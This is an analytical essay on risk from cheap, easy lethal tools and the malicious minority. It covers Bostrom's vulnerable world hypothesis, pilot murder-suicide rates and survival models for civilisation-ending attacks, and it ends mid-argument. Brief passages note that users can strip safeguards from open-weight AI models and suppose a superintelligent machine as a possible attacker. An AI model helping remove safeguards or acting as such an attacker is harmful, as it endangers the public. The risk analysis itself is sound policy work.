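# Easy-to-use lethal tools and the power of a small malicious minority: assessing the risk and choosing a response

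## What changes when a lethal tool becomes easy to use

Weapons that can kill thousands of people at once have mostly belonged to states, because making them takes rare materials, trained staff and years of work. If tools of the same power became cheap and simple, the harm would depend largely on the malicious minority, the small share of people who would use a lethal tool to cause mass harm if they could. Biologists, computer security researchers and AI companies work on versions of this problem, and governments face it when they decide who may order synthetic DNA or download a powerful AI model.

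### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

The best-known treatment is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He calls this case "easy nukes".

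Szilard's first thought is to keep the discovery secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If he refuses, few will listen. Even if he got the US government to shut every university physics department, the expelled students would try to guess the reason. Some would guess right, and a few of those would tell their friends or publish. Physicists abroad would make the same discovery on their own.

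Banning the materials would work no better, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Even if a government outlawed glassmaking and confiscated windowpanes, shards would lie around for a long time, and people would hide their batteries before the police arrived. Civilisation could not survive without metal. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and face execution on the spot for owning banned materials.

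That leaves deterrence, which works on people who care what happens to them. It fails against what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual: actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He expects some to act from hatred or revenge, some from delusion, some as part of an extortion plot, and some just to see what would happen. He argues that for almost any action, however self-defeating, some fraction of a large enough population will take it.

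No such bomb exists, but the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody could have known this in advance. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy is not what makes bombs expensive. Expert intuition was also unreliable. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen's argument shows that an easy route to mass destruction was conceivable in 1933, but it gives no reason to think that one exists in biology or anywhere else.

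### How easy, and how destructive

Bostrom generalises from the example to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means roughly present conditions, in which police cannot reliably stop a small group before it acts, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Leaving this condition would require, among other things, far more intensive surveillance. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

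A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under present conditions, the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilisation with it. Other vulnerabilities in Bostrom's scheme work through ordinary motives, as when two nuclear powers each gain by striking first, but this one needs only rare motives and wide access. If one person in a million would use a weapon, a handful of owners is little cause for alarm, but a billion owners would include about a thousand who would use it.

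Ease and destructiveness trade off against each other, as Bostrom shows with two cases that require the same effort. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world, and he thinks it might not reach the Type-1 threshold. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point. That world crosses the threshold, and he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

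Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each small bomb killed 50,000 people. Killing 15 per cent of eight billion people would then take 24,000 bombs. The economy would collapse much sooner, perhaps after hundreds of cities had been ruined. Even that many successes would be hard to achieve when each team needs a year, whereas one success with the pathogen would be enough.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He sees a range of positions between the two. An assessor can leave the dispute unsettled, because a tool that falls far short of a Type-1 vulnerability may still kill a great many people. Bostrom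 thinks even the few-kiloton bomb would make a well-funded group such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo substantially more dangerous.

### Joy, Rees and Amodei

The computer scientist Bill Joy raised this worry before Bostrom's paper, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, while chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also saw that self-replication changes the scale of harm, because an organism or tiny machine that copies itself can start small and spread, while a bomb goes off only once.

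Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Joy's view that knowledge alone would be enough was therefore premature.

In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine" and stressed that one person's error could do as much damage as one person's malice. He doubted that the world would ever reach that point, comparing it to a house of cards too tall to build. He expected that long before then, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and that repeated outrages nobody could prevent might slowly corrode society. This milder forecast is probably more useful for policymakers, because it describes a risk that builds well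 short of doomsday.

Joy and Rees had mostly imagined that the technology itself would come within ordinary people's reach. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes another route, in which the task stays hard but an AI makes the person able to do it. He compares this to technical support that talks a customer through a repair, except that the help would last for weeks or months and the product would be a biological weapon. This worries him because people who have the skill today seldom have the motive. He thinks an attack is unlikely the moment one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk that, with millions of people able to attempt one over a few years, a major attack will happen.

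### What "easy" can mean

A lethal tool becomes easier to use when its equipment and materials get cheaper, so that more people can afford them. Joy mostly had this in mind. It also becomes easier to use when it requires less skill, which is Amodei's concern, or fewer accomplices. People tend to overlook the need for fewer accomplices, but it may matter a great deal. Someone working alone avoids the problems of Bostrom's five-person team, in which every member has to want the outcome or believe a cover story, and any of them may lose their nerve or go to the police.

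These changes don't have to happen together. The general principle of a fission bomb has been public for decades, but the fissile material is still very hard to get. Producing it is the bottleneck, the step that still stops most attempts after other steps have become easier. Analysts use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker can do with a tool than with what was available before. Large uplift on a step that was never the bottleneck may change very little.

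AI affects an attacker's need for skill and for accomplices in different ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A chatbot is a model with an interface and perhaps some filters. An AI agent plans towards a goal, works through many steps and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. A model that answers questions can reduce the skill an attack requires. An agent might also stand in for an accomplice, at least for work done on a computer.

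Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and offer tiered access, with stronger or less restricted versions only for vetted users. It has no such control over copies of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily, and estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the capability. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. On these figures, it may be under a year.

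Nearly all of these tools have both legitimate and harmful uses. A model that helps a pharmacologist might also help a poisoner, so restrictions usually make the tools less useful to honest users.

### Attack and accident

Joy wrote of "accidents and abuses" together, but an assessor should separate them. Bostrom's category for pure accidents is the Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology with a hidden risk devastates civilisation although nobody intended it. He introduces the category with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because the scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

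Everyone who uses a tool, even someone careful and well-meaning, adds to the risk of accident, but only the malicious minority adds to the risk of attack. Training and caution prevent mistakes, but they do almost nothing to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

The cause of a biological disaster can be hard to establish afterwards. In 2017 Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. Covid-19 then led to a dispute over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory or jumped from an animal. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the laboratory account, the two men agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two health agencies from a list of eleven judged a laboratory leak more likely than not by the end of 2024. None had done so by that December, which put Pinker in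 line to win, but he told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) acknowledged that winning would not settle the scientific question. Any count of past biological accidents has to deal with unresolved cases like this one.

### Four numbers to estimate

For deliberate attacks, an assessor needs to estimate four quantities:

- the number of people with access to the tool
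- the share of them who would attack in a given year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the harm per success

In the simplest case, where each attacker makes one attempt, multiplying these factors gives the expected harm per year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use nearly the same scheme for nine kinds of cyberattack. They start from the number of attackers, whereas the list above splits that number into people with access and the share who would attack. They also allow for repeated attempts, which matters for crimes that someone can commit every week. In their models, all the factors contributed to the effect of AI, in proportions that varied by scenario, and no single factor accounted for most of it. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

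The four quantities can affect one another. Bostrom expects that a first successful attack would give many more people the idea, raising the share who would try. Harm per success depends on the victims' defences as much as on the weapon. In Nielsen's example, a pathogen's power to start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it. The offence-defence balance describes this relation in general, comparing the resources needed to attack with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack.

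Different policies affect different terms of the product. Non-proliferation, which keeps a dangerous capability from most people, reduces the number of people with access. Resilience aims to reduce the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does if it succeeds, whoever holds the capability. Some policies also bring centralisation, the concentration in a few bodies of the power to decide who may use a technology or to watch those who do. The product doesn't include this drawback, so an assessor has to weigh it separately.

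Some of the four quantities are much harder to estimate than others. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of attack, the experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Part of the reason is that a probability cannot exceed one, while a headcount has no such limit. Cybercrime at least leaves victims and records to count. It is even harder to observe what share of people would use a weapon that almost nobody has ever had.

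## Estimating how many people would use it to kill

To estimate how many people would use such a tool to kill, an assessor can look at what people who already have lethal means in ordinary life have done with them. Asking people can't provide this number, because anyone planning a massacre has good reason to lie about it, and many people who boast of planning one will never try.

The assessor picks a group whose members could kill many people on almost any working day, counts their attempts at deliberate mass killing, and divides by person-years of access (one person holding the means for one year is one person-year). The assessor then adjusts this rate for how the new tool and its users differ from the old ones. Calculating the rate takes only arithmetic, though the records are patchy. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about the adjustment, which is mostly judgement.

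Airline pilots are probably the best group available for this estimate. There are far more gun owners and lorry drivers, but few of them could kill a hundred people at once. Investigators also look closely at almost every airliner crash.

### Pilots who crashed their planes on purpose

Between January 1990 and November 2026, pilots deliberately crashed at least three passenger airliners in cases with little official dispute: a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994 (44 dead), LAM Mozambique Airlines Flight 470 in 2013 (33 dead) and Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015 (150 dead).

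Governments disagree about two more crashes. Smithsonian Magazine lists the 1997 crash of SilkAir Flight 185, which killed 104 people, as a suspected case, but Indonesian investigators left the cause undetermined. The magazine also notes that US investigators blamed the first officer for the 1999 EgyptAir crash, which killed 217. Egypt's authorities blamed a mechanical fault. Another three crashes are unresolved: Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in 2014, a China Eastern flight in 2022 and Air India Flight 171 in 2025. According to *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* (James, 2026), India's government told the Supreme Court on 18 November that the Air India investigators needed two to three more weeks.

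The aim is to measure willingness, so failed attempts count too. Deccan Chronicle's *Pilots At The Controls* (2026) describes two. In October 2023 an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of a Horizon Air jet carrying more than 80 people tried to cut the engines. On 30 September 2026 a pilot flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv stabbed his colleague and apparently tried to crash the plane before passengers and crew overpowered him. There may well be others that drew less attention.

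The number of pilots is less certain than the number of crashes. Airlines probably employed fewer than 200,000 pilots in the early 1990s and clearly employed more than that by the 2020s. An assumed average of 200,000 gives 7.4 million pilot-years over 37 years. If the true average were 300,000, every rate in the table would fall by a third.

| What the count includes | Events | Attempts per million pilot-years |
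|---|---|---|
| Crashes with little official dispute | 3 | 0.4 |
| Plus the two on which governments disagree | 5 | 0.7 |
| Plus the three unresolved crashes | 8 | 1.1 |
| Plus the two failed attempts | 10 | 1.4 |

With so few events, chance adds about as much uncertainty as classification does. The usual 95 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.2 attempts per million pilot-years for three events, and 0.6 to 2.5 for ten. One attempt per million pilot-years is a fair working figure, though the true rate could be several times lower or about twice as high.

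People often quote the share of fatal crashes that were deliberate instead. According to Smithsonian Magazine, crew members probably caused 24 of 7,244 fatal aviation accidents on purpose between 1993 and 2012, or 0.33 per cent. That is a share of crashes, most of them in small aircraft, and it can't be turned into a share of pilots. Laukkala, Vuorio and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* that the share rises when there are fewer accidents, even if the number of suicides stays the same.

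### What carries over to another tool

Pilots are a selected group, because regulators require regular medical checks and flight schools favour resilient applicants. Laukkala and colleagues cite a study of 28,000 male cockpit crew in Europe, whose suicide rate was 63 per cent of the expected rate. If willingness to kill others followed the same pattern, members of the public would be about 1.6 times as likely as pilots to try. That assumption is very uncertain, because suicide and mass murder are different acts.

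A pilot also usually has a colleague in the cockpit who can try to stop him. In 1982 the captain of a Japan Airlines flight, acting under delusions, tried to crash into Tokyo Bay. *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety* recounts that the co-pilot and flight engineer could not completely overcome him, but 150 of the 174 people on board survived. On the LAM and Germanwings flights, the pilot waited until his colleague had left the cockpit. Someone using a tool alone at home has no colleague to stop him, so the rate among pilots may underestimate how many people would use such a tool to kill.

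Other differences suggest that the rate is too high. A suicidal pilot already controls an aircraft, and the passengers are aboard whether or not he wants them dead. Laukkala and colleagues found nine US pilots who killed themselves by aircraft in the seven years to March 2017. The nine crashes killed only one passenger in total. People like these pilots might have no interest in a weapon whose sole purpose is to kill strangers.

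The airline figure therefore applies best to a tool that is already available and that one person acting alone could use to kill dozens or hundreds of people. It is a poor guide to anything that takes months of preparation.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that nothing would deter. He gives no data for this, and his figure is less similar to the one for pilots than it looks, because his is a share of people and theirs is a rate per year. At one attempt per million people a year, about ten in every million would have made an attempt after a decade with the means, which makes his estimate look cautious. But he is writing about people who would each destroy a city, and the pilots each killed a few hundred people at most. The people willing to destroy a city are presumably a small but unknown fraction of those willing to crash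 an airliner.

For a possible Type-1 vulnerability, Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere across a range of three to six powers of ten, halving the pool of attackers would prevent disaster in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, because it reduces the pool by only 0.3 of a power of ten. For less destructive tools, the size of the group matters more, because the harm rises roughly in proportion to the number of attackers.

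### Who would want to

The philosopher Émile Torres asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had one within reach. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) argues that a person who wants human extinction must be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning that they accept their own death and want everyone else's. Very few known enemies of society meet both conditions. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Most states and terrorists likewise have goals that require people to be alive.

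That leaves apocalyptic believers, radical environmentalists who think the biosphere would be better off without humans, and some negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimising suffering and might conclude that there would be less of it without people. Torres also includes superintelligent machines and "idiosyncratic" actors with private grievances, who are probably the largest group.

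Two of the idiosyncratic cases in Torres show how hard such people are to classify in advance. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 killed 13 people, and could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria if their largest bombs had worked. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge over a zoning dispute, armoured a bulldozer in 2004 and spent more than two hours demolishing buildings in his town. He was the only person who died, and residents sympathetic to him said he went out of his way not to hurt anyone. An assessor counting angry people with destructive means would have treated all three as the same kind of risk.

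*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023), a later typology, separates aims from motives. The aims are killing much of the population, destroying civilisation, provoking a global war and causing extinction. The distinction is useful because an estimate of willingness makes sense only for a stated aim.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of individuals among eight billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. The motives they mention are misanthropy after trauma, delusions of being instructed to end the world, and belief systems that make sense only to the person who holds them. A handful in eight billion is about one in a billion, a thousand times below Bostrom's figure, but they offer it as a minimum, and it covers a more extreme aim than his.

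Next they point out that an attack on this scale is currently much harder for one person than for a group, and that members of a group usually need to share the motive. This filters out most private reasons. People join violent movements out of family duty, because of a lover or for the thrill, but few would agree to the end of the world on those grounds. What can hold such a group together is ideology, and Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three of the most plausible kinds:

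- "cathartic utopianism", the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can follow, as in the cult Aum Shinrikyo
- extreme environmentalism
- a strong form of negative utilitarianism, which no violent group has yet openly adopted

Even these can limit what a group will do. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a few chosen survivors, so it had no use for a method that would leave the Earth uninhabitable.

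If one person in a million were willing and five people came together at random, the chance that all five were willing would be one in 10^30. Real groups form because recruitment and shared belief bring like-minded people together, but this takes time and leaves traces that police can find. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, at least in the near to medium term, partly because acting alone is difficult.

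If one person is enough to carry out an attack, that reassurance no longer holds. The estimate must again include people who are delusional, vengeful or merely curious, because none of them has to persuade anyone else to take part. Police would also have a harder job, because they can watch a few apocalyptic movements much more easily than an unknown number of people with private grudges.

### Why ability and motive have seldom met

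Amodei attributes the rarity of such attacks to the character of the people capable of them. Learning to make a biological weapon takes years of disciplined study, and people who manage it tend to have stable personalities, good careers and a lot to lose, while the typical would-be mass killer has none of these. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes most individual bad actors as disturbed and unpredictable, and suggests that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI. If he is right, the long training has unintentionally screened out such people, and an AI that supplies the skill would let them bypass it.

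There are exceptions. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government microbiologist, for example. Amodei also acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. The economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková (2003) compared 129 Hezbollah fighters who had died in action with the Lebanese population. Of the fighters, 47 per cent had at least a secondary education, against 38 per cent of the population, and a slightly smaller share had been poor. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that about two thirds of the violent Islamists whose schooling they could trace had gone to university, and that engineering was by far the most common subject.

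This evidence counts against any theory that education makes people peaceful. It counts less strongly against Amodei's argument, which is about a rare skill and people acting alone. An engineering degree doesn't teach anyone to grow a pathogen. Armed groups may also prefer competent recruits, and educated members leave fuller biographies for researchers to find.

Airline pilots are probably a better test, since they too train for years, pass regular checks and have careers to lose. Their suicide rate is about a third lower than expected. That difference is real, but it is much smaller than it would be if skill and motive were almost entirely separate, as Amodei suggests. A few pilots have also committed mass murder.

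Another explanation is that very few people have had the necessary skills. Suppose 30,000 people could carry out some attack, and they were as likely as airline pilots to try to kill people, at one per million each year. There would be about one attempt every 33 years, even if training had no effect on character.

If people have been safe only because few others had the skill to kill them, giving that skill to 30 million people would multiply attempts by a thousand. If the experts' character has also protected people, as Amodei claims, attempts would rise by more than that, because the average newcomer would be more dangerous than the average expert.

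### What happened when Britain changed its gas

The history of suicide in England and Wales suggests that willingness to kill depends partly on how convenient the means are. The estimate so far leaves this out, because it treats people as either willing or unwilling.

In the early 1960s, the gas in British homes contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers then moved to cleaner manufacturing processes and later to natural gas, which contains none. They did so for commercial reasons, so the change was close to a natural experiment. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew described it in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988). In 1963, 5,714 people killed themselves in England and Wales, 2,368 of them with domestic gas. By 1975, gas accounted for 23 suicides, and the total had fallen to 3,693.

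If everyone had switched to another method, the total would have stayed about the same. Instead, suicides by other methods rose from 3,346 to 3,670, which offset only about a seventh of the fall in gas deaths. Other causes may have contributed to the decline, though suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time. The most likely explanation is that many suicidal crises pass, and that people who had no lethal means within reach at the worst moment often survived.

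The comparison with mass murder has limits. Many mass killers plan for weeks or months, which gives them time to find a substitute if one method becomes unavailable. The gas evidence also concerns the removal of an easy method, and adding one may not have an equal and opposite effect. Nor can the size of the effect be applied to mass killing. The 1963 total was about 1.5 times the 1975 total, but that difference reflects the effect of convenience on people who already had other methods close at hand. The ordinary obstacles to mass killing are far greater, so removing them could matter more.

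The direction of the effect probably does carry over. Some people who would never spend a year preparing an attack might carry one out if it took an afternoon. But the airline figure already includes most of the effect of ease of use, because a pilot at the controls has the means at hand. An assessor who starts from that figure and multiplies it for ease of use would count the same effect twice.

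### Where estimates go wrong

Counting threats or dark thoughts as attempts is the easiest way to overestimate the number. In a survey cited by *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, 4.1 per cent of airline pilots said that within the past two weeks they had thought of harming themselves or of being better off dead. In a workforce of 200,000, that would be about 8,200 people at any one time. By contrast, even the most inclusive count in the table gives one attempted mass killing every three or four years.

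Threats are still worth acting on, because they can be a useful warning about one person even though they are a very poor basis for estimating how many people will act. Six of the nine American pilots in Laukkala and colleagues' study had told someone that they meant to kill themselves.

A rate from quiet years will instead be too low if the first attack gives other people the idea, as Bostrom expects. The aviation evidence on this is mixed. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a fatal US general aviation accident was 3.68 times as likely as before to be a pilot's suicide. By the third year the ratio was back near 1. The first-year increase was statistically significant, but it was based on four deaths. In January 2002 a teenager flew a small plane into an office tower in Tampa,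 leaving a note that praised Osama bin Laden.

For the period after the Germanwings crash, Laukkala and colleagues found a ratio of only 1.4, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.2, so the data are consistent with either a sharp fall or a fourfold rise. They suggest that hostile coverage of the pilot may have discouraged others from identifying with him. It seems sensible for planners to test a case in which attempts run at three or four times the normal rate for a year after the first success. Attempts close together are also harder to handle than the same number spread over a decade.

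Estimates also go wrong when they treat the malicious minority as a fixed group, because people enter and leave it. The Horizon Air pilot told police he was despondent, and the Japan Airlines captain was psychotic, but either man might have looked harmless a few years earlier. A rate per year is therefore safer than a headcount.

A tool can also give people new motives to use it. In passages quoted by Axios, Amodei worries that advances in biology might allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry. That would make a pathogen attractive to people who don't want to die or see humanity end, and who would therefore fail Torres's test. An estimate based on people willing to kill indiscriminately would leave them out.

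## Calculating the risk from a small minority

To calculate the risk, an assessor must combine a yearly rate of willingness, such as the one for airline pilots, with the number of people who have the means and how long they have them. The calculation is easiest for a weapon that would end civilisation in one successful attack, because there are no later attacks to count.

### When one success is enough

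Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses a model of this kind. Suppose that E people could each end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any given year. The chance that a particular person doesn't do it this year is 1 − P. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does it for y years is

(1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so the median is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. This approximation is accurate to about 5 per cent even when P is as high as 0.1. The mean survival time is 1 / (E × P), which is longer than the median because a few civilisations last a very long time.

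Sotos set E at about 180,000, the number of people who had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He assumed that all of them could make a plague that would end civilisation. With P at one in a million, E × P is 0.18 and civilisation's median survival time is 3.9 years (he reports 3.8). Its chance of lasting ten years is about 17 per cent.

He also considers the objection that an attacker would need a fortune as well as knowledge, to hire staff and buy equipment. If an attack cost $1 billion, 2,755 people and families could have paid for it in 2021, and the median would be about 250 years. If just one of them had a 15 per cent chance of attacking each year, the median would fall to 4.2 years.

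Torres makes a similar calculation for accidents. In a world of 10 billion people, 500 have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pushing it by mistake. The chance that nobody does so in a decade is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent, so disaster is more than 99 per cent likely.

| Who could end civilisation | Number (E) | Yearly chance for each (P) | E × P | Median survival |
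|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of papers on genetic techniques | 180,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 3.9 years |
| Billionaires | 2,755 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0028 | 250 years |
| People with a doomsday button | 500 | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 years |

Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) uses this risk to explain why humans see no sign of alien civilisations, the puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Cooper proposes that every species that reaches the space age almost immediately works out its own genetic chemistry, and then dies when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. In the survival model, even a small E × P eventually leads to that end. If, for illustration, civilisations lasted 8,000 years on average and the danger was the same every year, E × P would be one in 8,000 and the median survival time about 5,500 years.

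These medians range from about a year to several thousand years, entirely because of differences in E × P. With a yearly chance of one in a million each, 125 people would produce an average of 8,000 years, whereas Sotos assumes 180,000 people. Torres assumes only 500 people but gives each a yearly chance of one in a thousand. If that chance were one in a million, the risk per decade would fall from 99 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Neither Sotos nor Torres measured P. They chose round numbers to show what follows from them, so their results are no better supported than those numbers.

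Someone deciding whether to license one more laboratory should look at how much it adds to the yearly risk, because the change in the median can mislead. Sotos estimated how much a superintelligent machine would shorten the median if it were no more likely to attack than a human. It would do so by 28 days if it joined 3,000 capable biologists, but by less than seven hours if it joined 30,000. He concludes that such a machine might hardly matter in a world where many people could already end civilisation. But the machine would add the same one in a million to the yearly risk in both cases. It shortens the median by less in the larger group only because the median is already shorter.

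### What the model takes for granted

Sotos counts only people who know how to end civilisation, so his P has to include both the chance that such a person tries and the chance that the attempt succeeds. The working rate for pilots is also about one in a million a year, but it counts attempts to destroy an aircraft. An assessor who used it for P would be assuming that every attempt succeeds and that everyone willing to kill a planeload of passengers would also kill billions. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median for the 180,000 authors would rise from 3.9 years to nearly 400.

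Authorship is a poor guide to who has the ability. A paper on genetic techniques may list a statistician or a clinician who did none of the laboratory work, while a skilled technician, or a scientist in a secret weapons programme, may publish nothing. It is also uncertain whether anyone has the ability. Sotos argues that some people must already be able to engineer a pandemic virus, because nobody in the dispute over Covid-19's origin claimed that it was beyond human skill. But he accepts that Covid-19 was not the kind of plague that ends civilisation. His claim that such a pathogen is possible is a hypothesis, which he defends on the ground that nobody can rule it out. If the hypothesis is wrong, the number of people able to make one is zero, regardless of how many have published on genetic techniques.

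The model also gives everyone the same P, which is a fairly harmless simplification. For a given average, differences between people slightly lower the chance of survival. If two people each have a 10 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that neither does is 81 per cent. If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other none, it is 80 per cent. The effect almost vanishes when all the probabilities are tiny. It is visible among the billionaires only because one of them is so dangerous. Spreading the same total risk evenly across all 2,755 would raise the median from 4.2 years to 4.5.

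Uncertainty about the average has the opposite effect, and a much larger one. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that all of the 180,000 pose a yearly risk of two in a million each or that none of them poses any risk, perhaps because no such pathogen is possible. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of civilisation lasting ten years is now 51 per cent instead of 17. Civilisation is safe if there is no risk, while doubling the risk lowers its chance of lasting ten years only from 17 per cent to about 3. A median of 3.9 years therefore follows only if the assessor is sure of the inputs, and Sotos calls his discussion of them "necessarily speculative".

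This is less comforting than it looks for a government that has to act now, because uncertainty about the average only lowers the first-year risk from about 16 per cent to 15 per cent. The difference grows in later years, as survival becomes evidence that the danger was never there.

Independence is the assumption with the most evidence against it. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (White, 2013) cites studies that treat terrorism as self-exciting, meaning that each attack makes another more likely for a while. Researchers have fitted such models to aircraft hijackings, insurgent attacks in Iraq, and terrorism in Colombia and South-East Asia. If one successful attack is enough to end civilisation, this effect matters only when a failed attempt inspires another. With less powerful weapons, it makes quiet spells longer and bad years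 worse, even if the average number of attacks stays the same.

Both quiet and violent periods can mislead a forecaster, as White shows with the assassination of US presidents. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster relying on history would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who held office between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster using that record in 1902 would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

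### Experts and novices

Most lethal tools couldn't end civilisation, and for these the assessor needs the expected number of successful attacks a year. This is the number of people with access to the tool, multiplied by the share willing to attack with it in a given year and by their chance of success. Skill varies so much that it is worth calculating this separately for experts and novices and adding the results.

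The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100,000 experts could use a tool, that each has a one in 10 million chance of trying to kill with it in a given year, and that 30 per cent of their attempts succeed. Another 100 million people have access to the tool but no training. One in a million of them tries each year, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds.

| Situation | Expert successes a year | Novice successes a year | Total | Chance of at least one in ten years |
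|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices almost always fail | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4% |
| Novice success rises to 1% | 0.003 | 1.0 | about 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| Safeguards then stop 99% of novice attempts | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 12% |

In the first situation, experts account for three quarters of the danger, though they make only one attempt a century and novices make a hundred a year. Vetting the experts is sensible here. If it halved the share who were willing, the total would fall from 0.004 to 0.0025. Once novices succeed 1 per cent of the time, the same vetting makes almost no difference.

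The number of attempts is the same in the first two situations. Police who counted plots would see about a hundred failed amateur plots a year in the first and about 99 in the second, so they would get no warning from the count. They would have to study how close the failed plots came to working.

Safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts would cut the total from one success a year to one every 77 years, which is still more than three times the original rate of 0.004 a year. To get back to that rate, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts.

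Even the 99 per cent figure might hold for a year and then fall sharply if one of the people who got through published the method. Easier use may also make more novices willing to try. If it tripled the share who tried, the last total in the table would rise from 0.013 to 0.033. If the original estimate of willingness is ten times too high, the estimated number of novice successes is also ten times too high. The expert-based models of cyberattack described earlier multiply similar factors and have the same weakness.

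### Why halving the attackers might change so little

In all these calculations, halving the share of people willing to attack halves the expected number of attacks. Bostrom expects a much smaller cut in Type-1 risk, 5 or 10 per cent, but he is estimating the chance that civilisation will be devastated at all, by a technology whose power nobody knows beforehand.

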